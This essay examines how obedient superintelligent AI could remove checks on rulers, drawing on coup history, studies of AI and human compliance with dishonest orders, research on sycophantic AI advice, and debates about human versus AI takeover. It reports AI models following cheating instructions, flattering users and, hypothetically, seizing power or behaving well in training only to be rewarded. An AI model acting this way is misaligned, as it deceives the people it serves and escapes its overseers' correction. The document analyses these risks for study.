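A ruler can't subdue a crowd alone. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the hard part of a coup today may be convincing the soldiers. If a man announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can phone soldiers they know to ask if it is true. With an army of robots, whoever has administrator access controls the weapons and doesn't have to convince anyone. The podcast had earlier interviewed Tom Davidson about AI-enabled coups, which could be very hard to reverse.

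Someone could get that access in several ways. A president who lawfully commands the army might have robots built that obey the president personally. Engineers might secretly train the machines to obey the engineers themselves. Or a company might have AI powerful enough to defeat the state's forces.

If machines did all the fighting and policing, obedient AI would almost certainly remove this check. It is much less certain when machines might take over that work, or whether people would allow it. Factories would first have to build the robots, and until there were enough of them, human soldiers could still stop whoever was building them.

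### Officials who can stall

Officials can resist more quietly than soldiers, by losing a file or asking for the order in writing. Köbis and colleagues tested whether machines would be more compliant than people. They asked 390 people to write instructions for someone who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. The writers earned more if the reported numbers were higher, so they could gain by asking for false reports. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to several AI models. In a second game, the reports were about earnings, on which participants owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

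When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models complied about 95% of the time in the dice game and 60% in the tax game.

Small differences in compliance matter more when an order needs many people to carry it out. Suppose an illegal order needs five officials, and each independently has a 40% chance of complying. All five will comply only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). If each has a 95% chance, all five will comply about 77% of the time. But real officials risk much more than the few cents at stake in the dice game, and they don't decide independently, since the second may give in after seeing what happened to the first. The calculation therefore exaggerates how well a civil service would resist a determined ruler.

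Companies have since replaced the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even those models cheated much less when the instructions ended with an explicit ban on false reports. So designers can build some refusal into AI, but a fully obedient system would not have it.

### Workers and taxpayers who can withhold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a coup. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. As Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said in the interview, "life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI did the work and the fighting, a state could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits and would have little reason to represent its citizens.

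Bueno de Mesquita's theory also implies that a ruler who needs no supporters has nobody to please. Even a very cheap water system would not help him stay in power, though he might still build one out of kindness.

But being needed isn't enough to protect people. Leopold's soldiers maimed Congolese villagers because he needed their labour. North Korea, which Duvenaud gives as an example of terrible government, also needs its people to work. The need for labour protects people when they can strike, leave or vote, and a ruler with enough reliable guards can prevent all three. Automated police might therefore take away workers' bargaining power long before machines took their jobs. If machines did take over the work, rulers would also lose one motive for brutality, because they would no longer need to force people to work.

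It is uncertain how soon workers would lose their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American output for over a century, through many waves of automation. Economists point out that people might keep some jobs even if machines did everything better, because the machines' time could be more valuable elsewhere. Duvenaud replies that employing people might not be worth the trouble, just as few firms would hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. If superintelligent AI could also run capable robots cheaply, he is probably right in the long run.

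### Rivals who can conspire

The plotters who killed a bully in a foraging band had to find out who was on their side before the bully found out. Finding allies secretly would be very difficult under a commander whose AI could read messages, watch cameras and detect who had stopped talking to whom. Duvenaud thinks governments might keep fully obedient AI for themselves and give the public restricted versions that won't help organise a really effective protest.

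Obedience could also help a rival. A general who overthrows a president has to win over other officers, but someone who stole control of an obedient AI might gain the whole army at once. The ruler could guard against this by making the AI obey only him, but then his bodyguards and engineers would have to trust him never to turn it on them, and some might try to stop him before he finished the change.

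If another country also had superintelligent AI, the two commanders could hold each other back even if neither needed the public. Whether obedient AI would remove the check from rivals depends on how many commanders there are and how well each guards the controls, so this forecast is among the least certain.

### Ignorance and death

Rulers' ignorance has caused many deaths, as in Mao's famine, but it has also protected some people. Farmers who hid grain from tax collectors could eat it, and dissidents survived because the police didn't know who they were. AI could count crops from satellite pictures and trace payments without help from local officials. Much of this would not require superintelligence, so of all these forecasts, the end of a ruler's ignorance about his subjects may need the least new technology.

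Death has ended even very secure reigns. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors began to release large numbers of prisoners. A superintelligent AI might find ways to slow ageing, but nobody knows how much it can be slowed or how long the treatments would take to test.

Even without living longer, a commander could order the AI to keep enforcing his laws after he died. Stalin's successors could abandon his policies because the people who had carried them out now took orders from the new leaders. An AI with permanent instructions might not allow that. But it would eventually meet situations the commander had never considered, and someone would have to decide in advance whether it should guess what he would have wanted or obey an heir.

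### Could the commander become a figurehead?

Duvenaud also raises the possibility that the person at the top would slowly lose power too. Kings once owned nearly everything and had absolute authority, yet many of their descendants became figureheads. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but other people made most of the new fortunes. Duvenaud fears that the human owners of a machine economy could likewise end up formally in charge of something they neither understand nor run.

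The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost power to people with interests of their own. Parliament could refuse to grant taxes until the king gave something in return. An obedient AI would not bargain, and the commander could always overrule it.

A commander could still lose control by approving decisions he didn't understand. If the AI made a million decisions a day and gave him a two-page summary, he would have real power only over the matters he thought to ask about. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people into this position, because companies and states that wait for human decisions will fall behind those that don't. Rival commanders would be under strong pressure of this kind. A commander with no rivals would have time to review decisions, but he might not use it.

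Whether a ruler ends up as a figurehead or an all-powerful commander, the process could begin in the same way. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose control of the state, perhaps until machines make up much of the army, and that somebody then seizes power quickly.

The commander would also depend on one machine instead of many people. Soldiers and officials who can refuse a ruler's orders can also warn him when something is wrong or help him shut a system down. If he had dismissed them all and the AI turned out to be less obedient than he thought, he would have nobody to help him.

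### Telling a machine what to achieve

AI might weaken the commander's own restraint as well as the checks on him. Köbis and colleagues found signs of this in their first two experiments, which had 597 and 801 participants and used the same dice game. Each participant saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the program.

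| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Everybody saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so the most dishonest report could gain only 25 cents. Yet most people who would not type a false number themselves seem to have been willing to turn a dial that made the program report one. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people cheat without telling the machine, or admitting to themselves, exactly what they want.

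The 15% figure is an imprecise measure of honesty because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accurate end, counted as honest. Someone who turned the dial at random would count as honest about 14% of the time, and some participants may have picked a middle setting without meaning to cheat. But the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead.

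How vague an instruction is seems to matter more than whether it goes to a machine or a person. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and in the dice game they didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In the tax game the difference was small, since they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%.

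Rulers have long given vague orders to people too. In 1170 four knights murdered Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, after hearing Henry II rage about him, and Henry could say he had never ordered it. But the knights might have done nothing, and Henry still had to do public penance. A commander who told an AI to "restore order in the province by Friday" could count on a result, and might never ask how the AI had achieved it.

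### Advice that always agrees

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often AI models are sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear, and how this affects those users. The question matters beyond rulers because nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked AI for relationship advice.

A study of 11 AI models found that, on average, they approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on an online forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention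 to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI that responded in one of these two ways. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

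| | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and that omission alone may have made participants less likely to consider it.

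People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to come back for advice. Many described the approving AI as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that it came from AI. Those told it came from AI trusted it less, but its approval influenced them just as much.

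Like many power experiments, these had no neutral group, so they can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologise. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The experiments mostly measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, and the participants had friends and relatives who might later tell them they were wrong. A commander could listen to the same AI for years and avoid everyone who disagreed with it.

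### The honest adviser and the flatterer

These results give some support to two opposite forecasts about a commander.

The hopeful forecast is that AI would end the false reporting that misled rulers such as Mao and Khrushchev. Unlike their officials, an AI would have no career to protect, and it could explain what would happen if the state took too much grain. It could also tell the commander when he had wronged someone. If criticism is what made Cheng and colleagues' participants more willing to apologise, an honest adviser might do him good.

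The gloomy forecast is that the commander would never accept such an adviser. Rulers have often surrounded themselves with people who agree with them, and ordinary users already prefer AI that agrees with them. Developers adjust their models partly according to users' ratings, which can make the models more flattering even if nobody intends it. A commander would be a user who also controlled the developers, so the developers would have a strong reason to satisfy him.

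Optimists reply that a superintelligent AI would not flatter by accident. To design weapons or outwit an opponent, it has to distinguish what is true from what someone would like to be true, so a system that constantly confused the two would not be very capable. The commander would therefore have to ask for flattery. People usually deceive themselves without noticing, but a commander who had told his AI to be gentler about his mistakes would probably remember doing so, and he might be ashamed of it because it would look like weakness.

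This is a good argument that the AI would know the truth, but it might still not tell the commander. He could get flattery without explicitly asking for it. Suppose his engineers offer him two versions of the system, and he picks the one that seems wiser and more balanced. That may be the more flattering version, since Cheng and colleagues' participants often thought the flattering AI was the objective one. After a dozen such choices, he could have a very flattering adviser and sincerely believe he had always asked for honesty.

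A ruler would be more likely to notice an AI's flattery about some subjects than others. A bridge's collapse would expose the AI's false claim that it was sound, but nothing comparable would happen to disprove its claim that he had been right to exile a critic. A ruler who cared only about results might therefore insist on the truth about bridges, harvests and enemy armies while his AI grew more flattering about his character. He would avoid many of Mao's practical mistakes, and the AI's accuracy on practical matters would give him a reason to believe what it said about him.

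## Would secure and unlimited power make its holder better or worse?

Every ruler so far has been able to lose power. A commander with obedient AI might have secure power, with no need to fear losing it or being punished for how he uses it. That security might make him worse, because nothing would restrain him, or better, because he would no longer act out of fear.

### Two forecasts

In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, debated this question with a writer who goes by cousin_it. They exchanged drafts for about a month, over about ten rounds, revising them to answer each other's points. They still disagreed when they published the results.

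Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that "secure power probably purifies" (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). He starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than harm. He thinks rulers have done terrible things mainly because they were competing for power, afraid of losing it, greedy for scarce things or badly informed. In his view, a commander with secure power and an honest, very capable AI adviser would have none of these problems, and might have centuries in which to think. Herd argues that people's characters depend heavily on their circumstances, so an ordinary person in this position would gradually become better.

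He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, and the risk of a very bad one at 1 to 10%.

In cousin_it's view, rulers have usually treated their subjects worse when they had more power over them and answered to them less. A ruler who needed nobody might neglect people, replace them with creatures he liked better, or remake them to suit his religion or politics. If several such rulers competed, those who spent the least on ordinary people would have the most left for fighting and would probably win.

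Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it acted on good values instead of one person's orders. Herd prefers a single commander only when the alternative is many rivals with AI that can invent new weapons. cousin_it would rather spread AI widely, because he expects defences to improve along with weapons.

Herd says his figures are uncertain guesses, but they are also hard to reconcile. He puts the chance that a truly horrible person ends up in control at the same 1 to 10%. He also lists ways a fairly decent ruler could go badly wrong, such as never accepting that AI minds can suffer. If the outcome is good at least 90% of the time, all of these dangers together can account for at most 10%. In the earlier example, where ruthless people were ten times as likely as others to win, they made up 9% of the winners, which would nearly reach the top of Herd's range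 before counting any other danger.

### Were past rulers cruel because they were afraid?

Many monarchs could expect to be killed if they lost their thrones, sometimes along with their families. Herd thinks the fear of this made them much crueller than they would otherwise have been.

The first Roman emperor, Augustus, fits this idea well. In 43 BC, while he was fighting for power, he and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. After defeating his last serious rival, he ruled for more than forty years with far less bloodshed. But Stalin had beaten all his open rivals by 1937, and in the next two years the Soviet police shot nearly 700,000 people. Fear of the Congolese could not explain what Leopold II did to them either, since they had no way to reach him.

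Stalin may still have felt threatened. If so, a commander would have to feel safe as well as be safe, and an AI could guarantee only the second. One reader of the debate pointed out that many people today are in no physical danger but still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd replied that this worry is much milder than the fear that someone will torture your family, and that the easiest way for a commander to win people's good opinion would be to give them good lives. He is probably right about most people, but a ruler may care more about one comedian who keeps mocking him.

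Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom in its last decades. He thinks the nobles were mostly selfish and seldom sadistic. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles, and some of the worst treatment came from nobles who faced financial ruin. He admits that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models, so the example is weak support.

A commenter on Herd's essay compared its argument to claiming that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that nearly everyone is sometimes tempted to hurt someone for gain, and that a decent person is one who doesn't. On this view, rulers who hurt people for money or sex are no less bad because they don't do it for the sake of hurting them. Herd answered that a commander would have no use for the money.

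In terms of the earlier model of temptation, the commenter is saying that rulers have had a very low *g*, the inner resistance to doing wrong, while Herd is saying that a commander's *b*, the gain from exploiting others, would be very low too. If both are right, the commander's behavior depends on which gains are left when money no longer matters, and sex is an obvious candidate. Herd expects that a ruler who isn't a sadist would prefer partners who like him. Many nobles presumably would have preferred that too, yet Herd accepts that they probably exploited serfs sexually.

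### When kindness costs almost nothing

In the earlier example, *b* was 10 and *g* was 3, so a person whom nobody could punish went ahead. Now suppose machines already make nearly everything a commander could want, and taking more from other people would gain him only 1. Since 1 is less than 3, he leaves them alone, even though nobody could punish him.

Helping people would be cheap too. Economists often assume that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If keeping everyone else in comfort costs *K* and the ruler owns *W*, his generosity costs him

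*ln(W) − ln(W − K)*

If he owns ten times *K*, he loses about 0.1 units of satisfaction. If he owns a million times *K*, he loses about a millionth of a unit, and even a faint wish for others to be happy might outweigh that. But the loss never reaches zero, so someone with no goodwill would still keep everything.

cousin_it doubts that people have even this much goodwill. Rich countries could prevent a lot of homelessness quite cheaply, he argues, and they don't. A commander would have an easier job than a politician, since he would only have to give an order and wouldn't need anyone's vote. But a billionaire doesn't need a vote to house a thousand families either, and most don't do it.

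Experiments with real money are more encouraging. Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy ran the dictator game with people who had at least €1 million in the bank. According to the Rotman School of Management, the millionaires gave away an average of €71.40 of every €100 when the other player had a low income, and 45.6% of them gave all of it. People in the usual experiments give a bit over a quarter.

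The comparison isn't quite fair, because in most of those experiments the other player was not especially poor. The researchers also did not assign wealth at random, so millionaires may differ from students in many other ways. €100 is at most a ten-thousandth of what these people had in the bank, so the result is weak evidence of self-sacrifice. But it is close to what Herd has in mind, because a commander would give up even less by being generous.

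In another version, the poorer player could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The millionaires then offered less, 63.9% on average. Perhaps they saw the first game as giving and the second as bargaining. If so, this small check on their power made them slightly less kind, which fits Herd's view that competition brings out the worst in people.

*Hyper-altruism*, or giving everything away, seems to depend on small stakes. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, 516 people promised part of a possible lottery prize of €5, €100 or €1,000 to charity before they knew whether they had won. They promised a smaller share of the larger prizes, and almost nobody gave away all of the €1,000. But they still promised roughly 20% of it, or about €200, which is far more than the entire €5 prize. For a commander's subjects, the amount would matter more than the share, and a thousandth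 of his wealth might be plenty.

*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports what happened when two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each, with almost no conditions. On average, these people spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. The charity figure, still about a sixth of the money, is a better guide to how they might treat strangers, because spending that benefits others can include a new fridge for the family.

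None of these studies made anybody secure for life, so they are better evidence of how people act when giving costs them little than of how they act when secure. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* reports that better-off people were more generous than others with money but less generous with their time. A commander would have endless money but still only 24 hours a day. He could tell his AI to look after people and then forget about them, which might be enough if he had worded the order well.

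### Wants that wealth doesn't satisfy

Some things stay scarce even when machines produce more goods. Only one person can be the most admired in the world, and no number of factories will make all of humanity share the same faith.

In *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015), Anderson, Hildreth and Howland reviewed research on the desire for respect and concluded that it is a basic human motive, since people's happiness, self-esteem and health seem to depend on how much others respect them. Two of them then tested whether people want respect itself or want more of it than others get.

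In the first experiment in *Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016), 226 students took part in groups of five. The researchers gave each student an invented rating, either 4 or 6 out of 7, of how much status the group had given them, and told them the others' average. Students with a 6 felt better when the others averaged 4 than when the others also averaged 6, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When everyone had the same rating, students felt no better with a 6 than with a 4.

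The second experiment was an online survey of 715 American adults. Each chose between two imaginary groups. In group A, the participant would have a status of 5 while the others averaged 6. In group B, the others averaged 4, and the researchers varied the participant's own status.

| Own status in group B | Share who preferred group B |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% |
| 4.50 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 44% |
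| 3.33 | 27% |

So about half would give up nearly a full point of status in order to be slightly above the others instead of below them. Anderson and Hildreth measured how much people care about relative status with

*γ = ln(x_B / x_A) / ln(y_B / y_A)*

Here *x* is the participant's own status in each group and *y* is everyone else's. For someone who finds the two groups equally attractive, *γ* shows how much relative status counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (nothing else matters). A person who finds them equally attractive when their own status in B is 4.08 has a *γ* of about 0.5. The estimated average *γ* was 0.52.

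That figure is probably less exact than it looks. In the bottom row of the table, group B offers lower status and the same ratio to everyone else's (3.33 to 4, versus 5 to 6), but 27% chose it anyway. Some of them may have looked at the gap instead of the ratio, and others may have clicked without thinking much. Still, the overall pattern is clear, and it didn't depend much on personality.

Status in these studies means respect and voluntary deference, which a ruler can't get by force. This may be good news, since a commander who wants real admiration has to earn it. Herd thinks forced worship would lose much of its appeal, and that most people would find it evil to alter others' minds to be adored. Dictators have often made crowds cheer on cue, but they did it partly to show possible rivals who was in charge, which a commander wouldn't need to do.

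A commander would already outrank everybody, which might easily satisfy his wish for status, though perhaps not if he were a narcissist. In a review described by the Association for Psychological Science, Stathis Grapsas and colleagues argue that narcissists satisfy this wish only briefly, because social rankings keep changing and even people at the top have to keep defending their position. A commander could still lose popularity, even though his official rank would not change.

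High status may also change the person who has it. *Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Christian Jordan and Nikhila Mahadevan, who surveyed 528 Canadian students three times, two weeks apart. Students who felt they had high status tended to become more arrogant and self-promoting, and students with these traits then wanted more status. Feeling liked and accepted had the opposite effect. The results varied with the questionnaire used, and Jordan calls them preliminary. But if they hold for rulers, secure power would make its holder better only if he also had friends who treated him as an equal, and a commander might find it hard to keep such friends.

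Some people like controlling others' lives even when they get nothing else from it. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) tested this in *Who wants Power?* with 1,800 people in six countries. Each participant first chose repeatedly between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. The first gave each stranger 2,000 points. The second gave one stranger 3,000 and the other a smaller amount, which the researchers adjusted until the participant didn't mind which payment was made. The participant then chose whether to decide for two new strangers or let somebody else decide. Since either payment was fine with them, they had no practical reason to care who chose.

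Of the 1,514 people for whom the researchers could find such a pair of payments, 41.4% gave up some of their own money to keep the decision, and 18.8% paid to avoid it. Those who paid to keep it gave up 8.2% of their money on average. They also tended to care less about equality and to view rule by strong leaders or the army more favorably. *Preferences for power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020) had already found, using a different game, that a substantial fraction of people accept less money in return for power over others.

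Wanting to decide isn't the same as wanting to do harm, and the sums were small. But a commander who enjoys deciding for people would lose something by letting them run their own lives, however rich he was. People who pay to avoid deciding for others are also unlikely to seek command of a superintelligent AI.

These wants weaken the argument from abundance. Suppose wealth cuts the material part of *b* to 1, but ruling people's lives is worth another 6 to the commander. Then *b* is 7 while *g* is still 3, so he goes ahead. If he wants to impose a religion, *g* might be zero, because he believes he is saving people. cousin_it mentions conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet plan to create a new kind of human. Superintelligent AI would make either project easier, as well as acts of kindness.

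### A ruler who can choose his subjects

cousin_it thinks that abuse depends mostly on the size of the gap in power. He suggests that a department head is likely to treat a junior clerk worse than a senior one. But parents have almost total power over a baby, and few of them abuse it. Herd points out that powerful people usually look after their children and pets too. What the stronger side wants seems to matter at least as much as the gap.

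Parents, however, evolved to love their own children, and a commander's subjects would be strangers to him. Pets may be a closer comparison. People are fond of dogs and have bred them for centuries to suit human tastes. Without meaning to be cruel, they have produced breeds with faces so flat that the dogs struggle to breathe. cousin_it worries that a rich and affectionate ruler could do the same with people, keeping the kinds that pleased him and designing new ones.

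He also compares humanity's position with that of Native Americans, whose labour the early United States mostly didn't need. Herd replies that settlers drove them out because they wanted their land, and that a commander with whole galaxies to use would not need anyone's land. This is convincing about farmland, but there is only one Earth, and a ruler who wanted all of the Italian coast for himself could not find another one in space.

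In comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay by Tom Davidson, two readers argued about whether a ruler with secure and unlimited power would want people around at all. One thought he would, because most human wants other than physical ones are about other people. A ruler who wants to be loved or feared, for example, needs people to love or fear him. The second reader replied that AIs could be funnier, kinder and more interesting company than any human, so a ruler who didn't care about people might replace them. This reader thought Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he had been able to replace people with whatever he preferred.

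The first reader expected most people to go on preferring human company, and pointed out that even a terrible society, unlike an empty world, might improve one day. A lonely commander might be the first person to spend decades with something designed to be better company than humans, and nobody knows how attached to human company people would stay after that.

### Comfort and the three-year-old

Herd thinks that what a ruler wants on the day he takes power matters less than what he would come to want. Herd can imagine everyone having to celebrate the ruler's own holiday every week for a thousand years, but he expects the ruler to grow out of worse ideas. Critics would call the ruler a tyrant and a fool, and he would probably ask his AI whether they had a point. He could safely listen to the answer because he would have no one to fear.

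A reader of the debate thought so much comfort would make the commander complacent. People often improve because something has gone wrong. A man whose friends stop calling may eventually ask why, but a commander could have his AI quickly supply better friends. The reader also thought Herd was assuming that other people share his interest in moral consistency. A Christian might find it just as hard to believe that anyone could live for centuries without trying to worship God.

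The reader then imagined a three-year-old commander. The AI gives the child whatever they ask for, and the child faces no difficulties and matures only if they ask to. This child seems unlikely to grow into a good adult. The reader doubted that an adult with unlimited power would do much better.

An adult has an important advantage over the child because he would only have to keep a conscience, not develop one. He already knows that other people have feelings, and he has had decades of practice getting along with them. But the story shows that being safe and having everything you want isn't enough for moral growth. Children learn not to bite partly because the other child screams or bites back, and adults may need such reminders too.

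The AI could provide them, but somebody would have to decide how. It might point out contradictions in what the commander said from one day to the next, or it might tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist. The reader saw no reason to expect the AI to lead the commander to Herd's own conclusion, roughly a wish for everyone to be free and happy, with plenty kept back for the ruler's own projects.

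Herd replied that he didn't expect anyone's values to change. He thinks an average person's values, applied with great power and intelligence, would already be good for people. In his essay, he argued instead that secure power makes people better over time. The argument in his reply is safer, because there is at least some evidence that people are generous when it takes little sacrifice, and hardly any about moral growth in people who face no difficulties.

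Even if power does purify, the result might be bad. Herd uses "purify" to mean making a person's beliefs and values more consistent with each other. He accepts that this would be very good or very bad, depending on whether those beliefs and values were good on balance. A mild bigot who thought hard enough might give up his bigotry, or he might become more extreme.

### Which comes first?

Herd's argument depends partly on time. If a commander has even a small chance each year of starting to reflect honestly, he will almost certainly do so within a few centuries. The same reader objected that the commander might do something irreversible first, such as altering his own mind so that he lost all interest in reflecting.

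A little mathematics shows how much this matters. Let *ε* be the yearly rate at which the commander begins honest reflection, and *δ* the yearly rate at which he makes a terrible choice that he can't undo. If both rates stay constant, the chance that reflection comes first is

*ε / (ε + δ)*

The rates in the table are only for illustration, because nobody has any idea of the real ones.

| Honest reflection, per year | Irreversible bad choice, per year | Chance that reflection comes first |
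|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | 25% |

If the commander has a 1% chance of reflecting each year and makes no irreversible choices, he has about an 86% chance of reflecting within 200 years and more than a 99% chance within 500. If he also has a 3% chance each year of making an irreversible choice, the chance that he reflects before making one never rises above 25%, even if he lives for ever. So a longer life helps only if he is careful to avoid irreversible choices in the meantime.

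The first rate might also fall. Suppose a commander starts with a 1% chance each year of reflecting honestly, but grows so used to comfort and praise that this chance shrinks by about 5% a year. Then the chance that he ever reflects is only about 18%, even if he never does anything irreversible.

Herd thinks that rulers would rarely commit to one path permanently, since that would mean giving up some of their own freedom. This is a good reason to expect a low *δ* for some choices, such as ordering the AI to enforce today's laws forever. But many irreversible acts don't feel like a loss of freedom to the person who commits them. Killing a group of people can't be undone, for example, but the ruler who orders it may feel that his options have increased.

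The formula also leaves out the possibility that reflection could begin in time but lead to the wrong answer, and that some bad choices might be partly repairable. It does suggest that a commander who wanted Herd to be right should put off anything permanent for as long as possible.

### More than one ruler

All of this assumes a single commander. Several commanders would have reason to fear each other, so the good circumstances Herd describes would no longer exist. He concluded in an earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024), that the world could survive a handful of superintelligent AIs under different governments for a while, but not indefinitely.

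cousin_it agrees that competition would be dangerous, and adds that the rulers who cared least would win it. This depends on how much kindness costs. Imagine two rulers whose economies would each grow by 10% a year if they reinvested everything. One of them spends a hundredth of that growth on his people, so his economy grows by 9.9%. After a century the selfish ruler's economy is only about a tenth bigger. If the generous ruler spends half of the growth on his people, the selfish one ends up with an economy about 100 times as big.

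So competition might leave room for a little generosity, and with such large economies a little could make people very well off. Herd makes much the same point about setting aside 1%. But if even a small lead decides a war, rulers would be afraid to give away anything they could spend on weapons. cousin_it expects this, and thinks competition can use up any amount of wealth.

### Would an AI ruler be better than a human one?

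A human with unlimited power may be so risky that an AI that took power for itself would be less bad. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson argued that this is plausible.

He begins with how humans and AIs learn to behave. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often does too. AI developers reward their models for being kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any parent can watch a child. He therefore expects the average AI to be nicer than the average human.

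But an average AI wouldn't necessarily seize power, and neither would an average human. If an AI takes over, its training has clearly failed in some way, and we know much less about the range of values AIs might have than about the range among people. Suppose, for illustration, that kindness follows a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 among AIs. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the humans who do so will average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6. The AIs that take over would then be less kind than the humans who do, even though AIs are kinder on average.

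Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the danger from AI. An AI with fairly good values might still seize power because its developers failed to make it accept human control. A human who seized power would probably be unusually selfish and might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI ruler to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human could avoid many of them by taking an AI's advice.

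Like Herd, he concedes that a human ruler surrounded by abundance would have less reason to mistreat people and might behave better once his power was safe. He also concedes that he expects developers to train future AI more on completing tasks and less on being kind, which could produce an AI ruler that cares about efficiency and fills the universe with nothing of value. Another version of the essay, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, also says that a human is less likely than an AI to have completely alien values. On balance, he still leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

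Several readers objected in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One said the argument works only if it is fairly easy to give AI good values. Another mentioned an AI system that was supposed to recognise tumours in pictures but had learned to recognise rulers instead. A more capable system might pick up a goal that is just as far from the intended one and much harder to notice. A third reader argued that good behaviour in training proves little, because a clever enough AI would behave well to be rewarded, whatever its goals.

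Other readers thought an AI was more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction, since hardly any humans want that. One added that even terrible dictators seldom care what happens in other galaxies, so people far away might live quite well. Another replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might claim all the energy in those galaxies for himself.

Davidson's question differs slightly from the one about a commander, because he compares a human who seizes power with an AI that does, and a commander might have come to power legally. If the AI obeys its commander, its developers have succeeded in controlling what it does, so the third reader's doubts about training would have turned out to be wrong or solvable. It's uncertain whether the same methods could have given the AI good values of its own, because teaching it to obey a person may be quite different from teaching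 it to care about people.

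## What could restrain a person who commands superintelligent AI?

Even people who expect secure power to make a commander kinder might want protection in case they are wrong. Checks work on people with ordinary amounts of power, so it helps to understand why.

### Leaders who have to explain themselves

In her 2009 doctoral thesis, *The Dark Side of Leadership*, Rus describes an experiment with 82 business students. Each believed they were leading a team of four over a computer network, but the other three members didn't exist. Some leaders could only give their subordinates feedback, while others could also reprimand or fire them. The leaders then divided 420 points among the team, and each point they kept was an entry in a lottery for €50 prizes. Just before dividing them, some leaders read that the experimenter would interview them about how they reached their decision.

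The table shows how many points the leaders kept on average. An equal share would have been 105.

| | Expected an interview | Expected no interview |
|---|---|---|
| Could reprimand or fire | 121 | 149 |
| Could only give feedback | 124 | 125 |

The more powerful leaders took more than the others only when they didn't expect anyone to ask them why. The experimenters didn't threaten the leaders with punishment, and even said they weren't interested in the actual split. An AI might do something similar by asking its commander for his reasons before carrying out an order. But the students expected to face a person whose opinion they might care about, and a commander could tell the AI to stop asking.

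Rus also surveyed 166 British managers. Among those who felt powerful, the ones who felt more accountable admitted to less selfish behaviour, such as taking credit for their subordinates' work. Accountability made no clear difference among managers who felt less powerful. The managers reported their own misconduct, and a survey can't show what caused it. But *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) found the same overall pattern in three studies.

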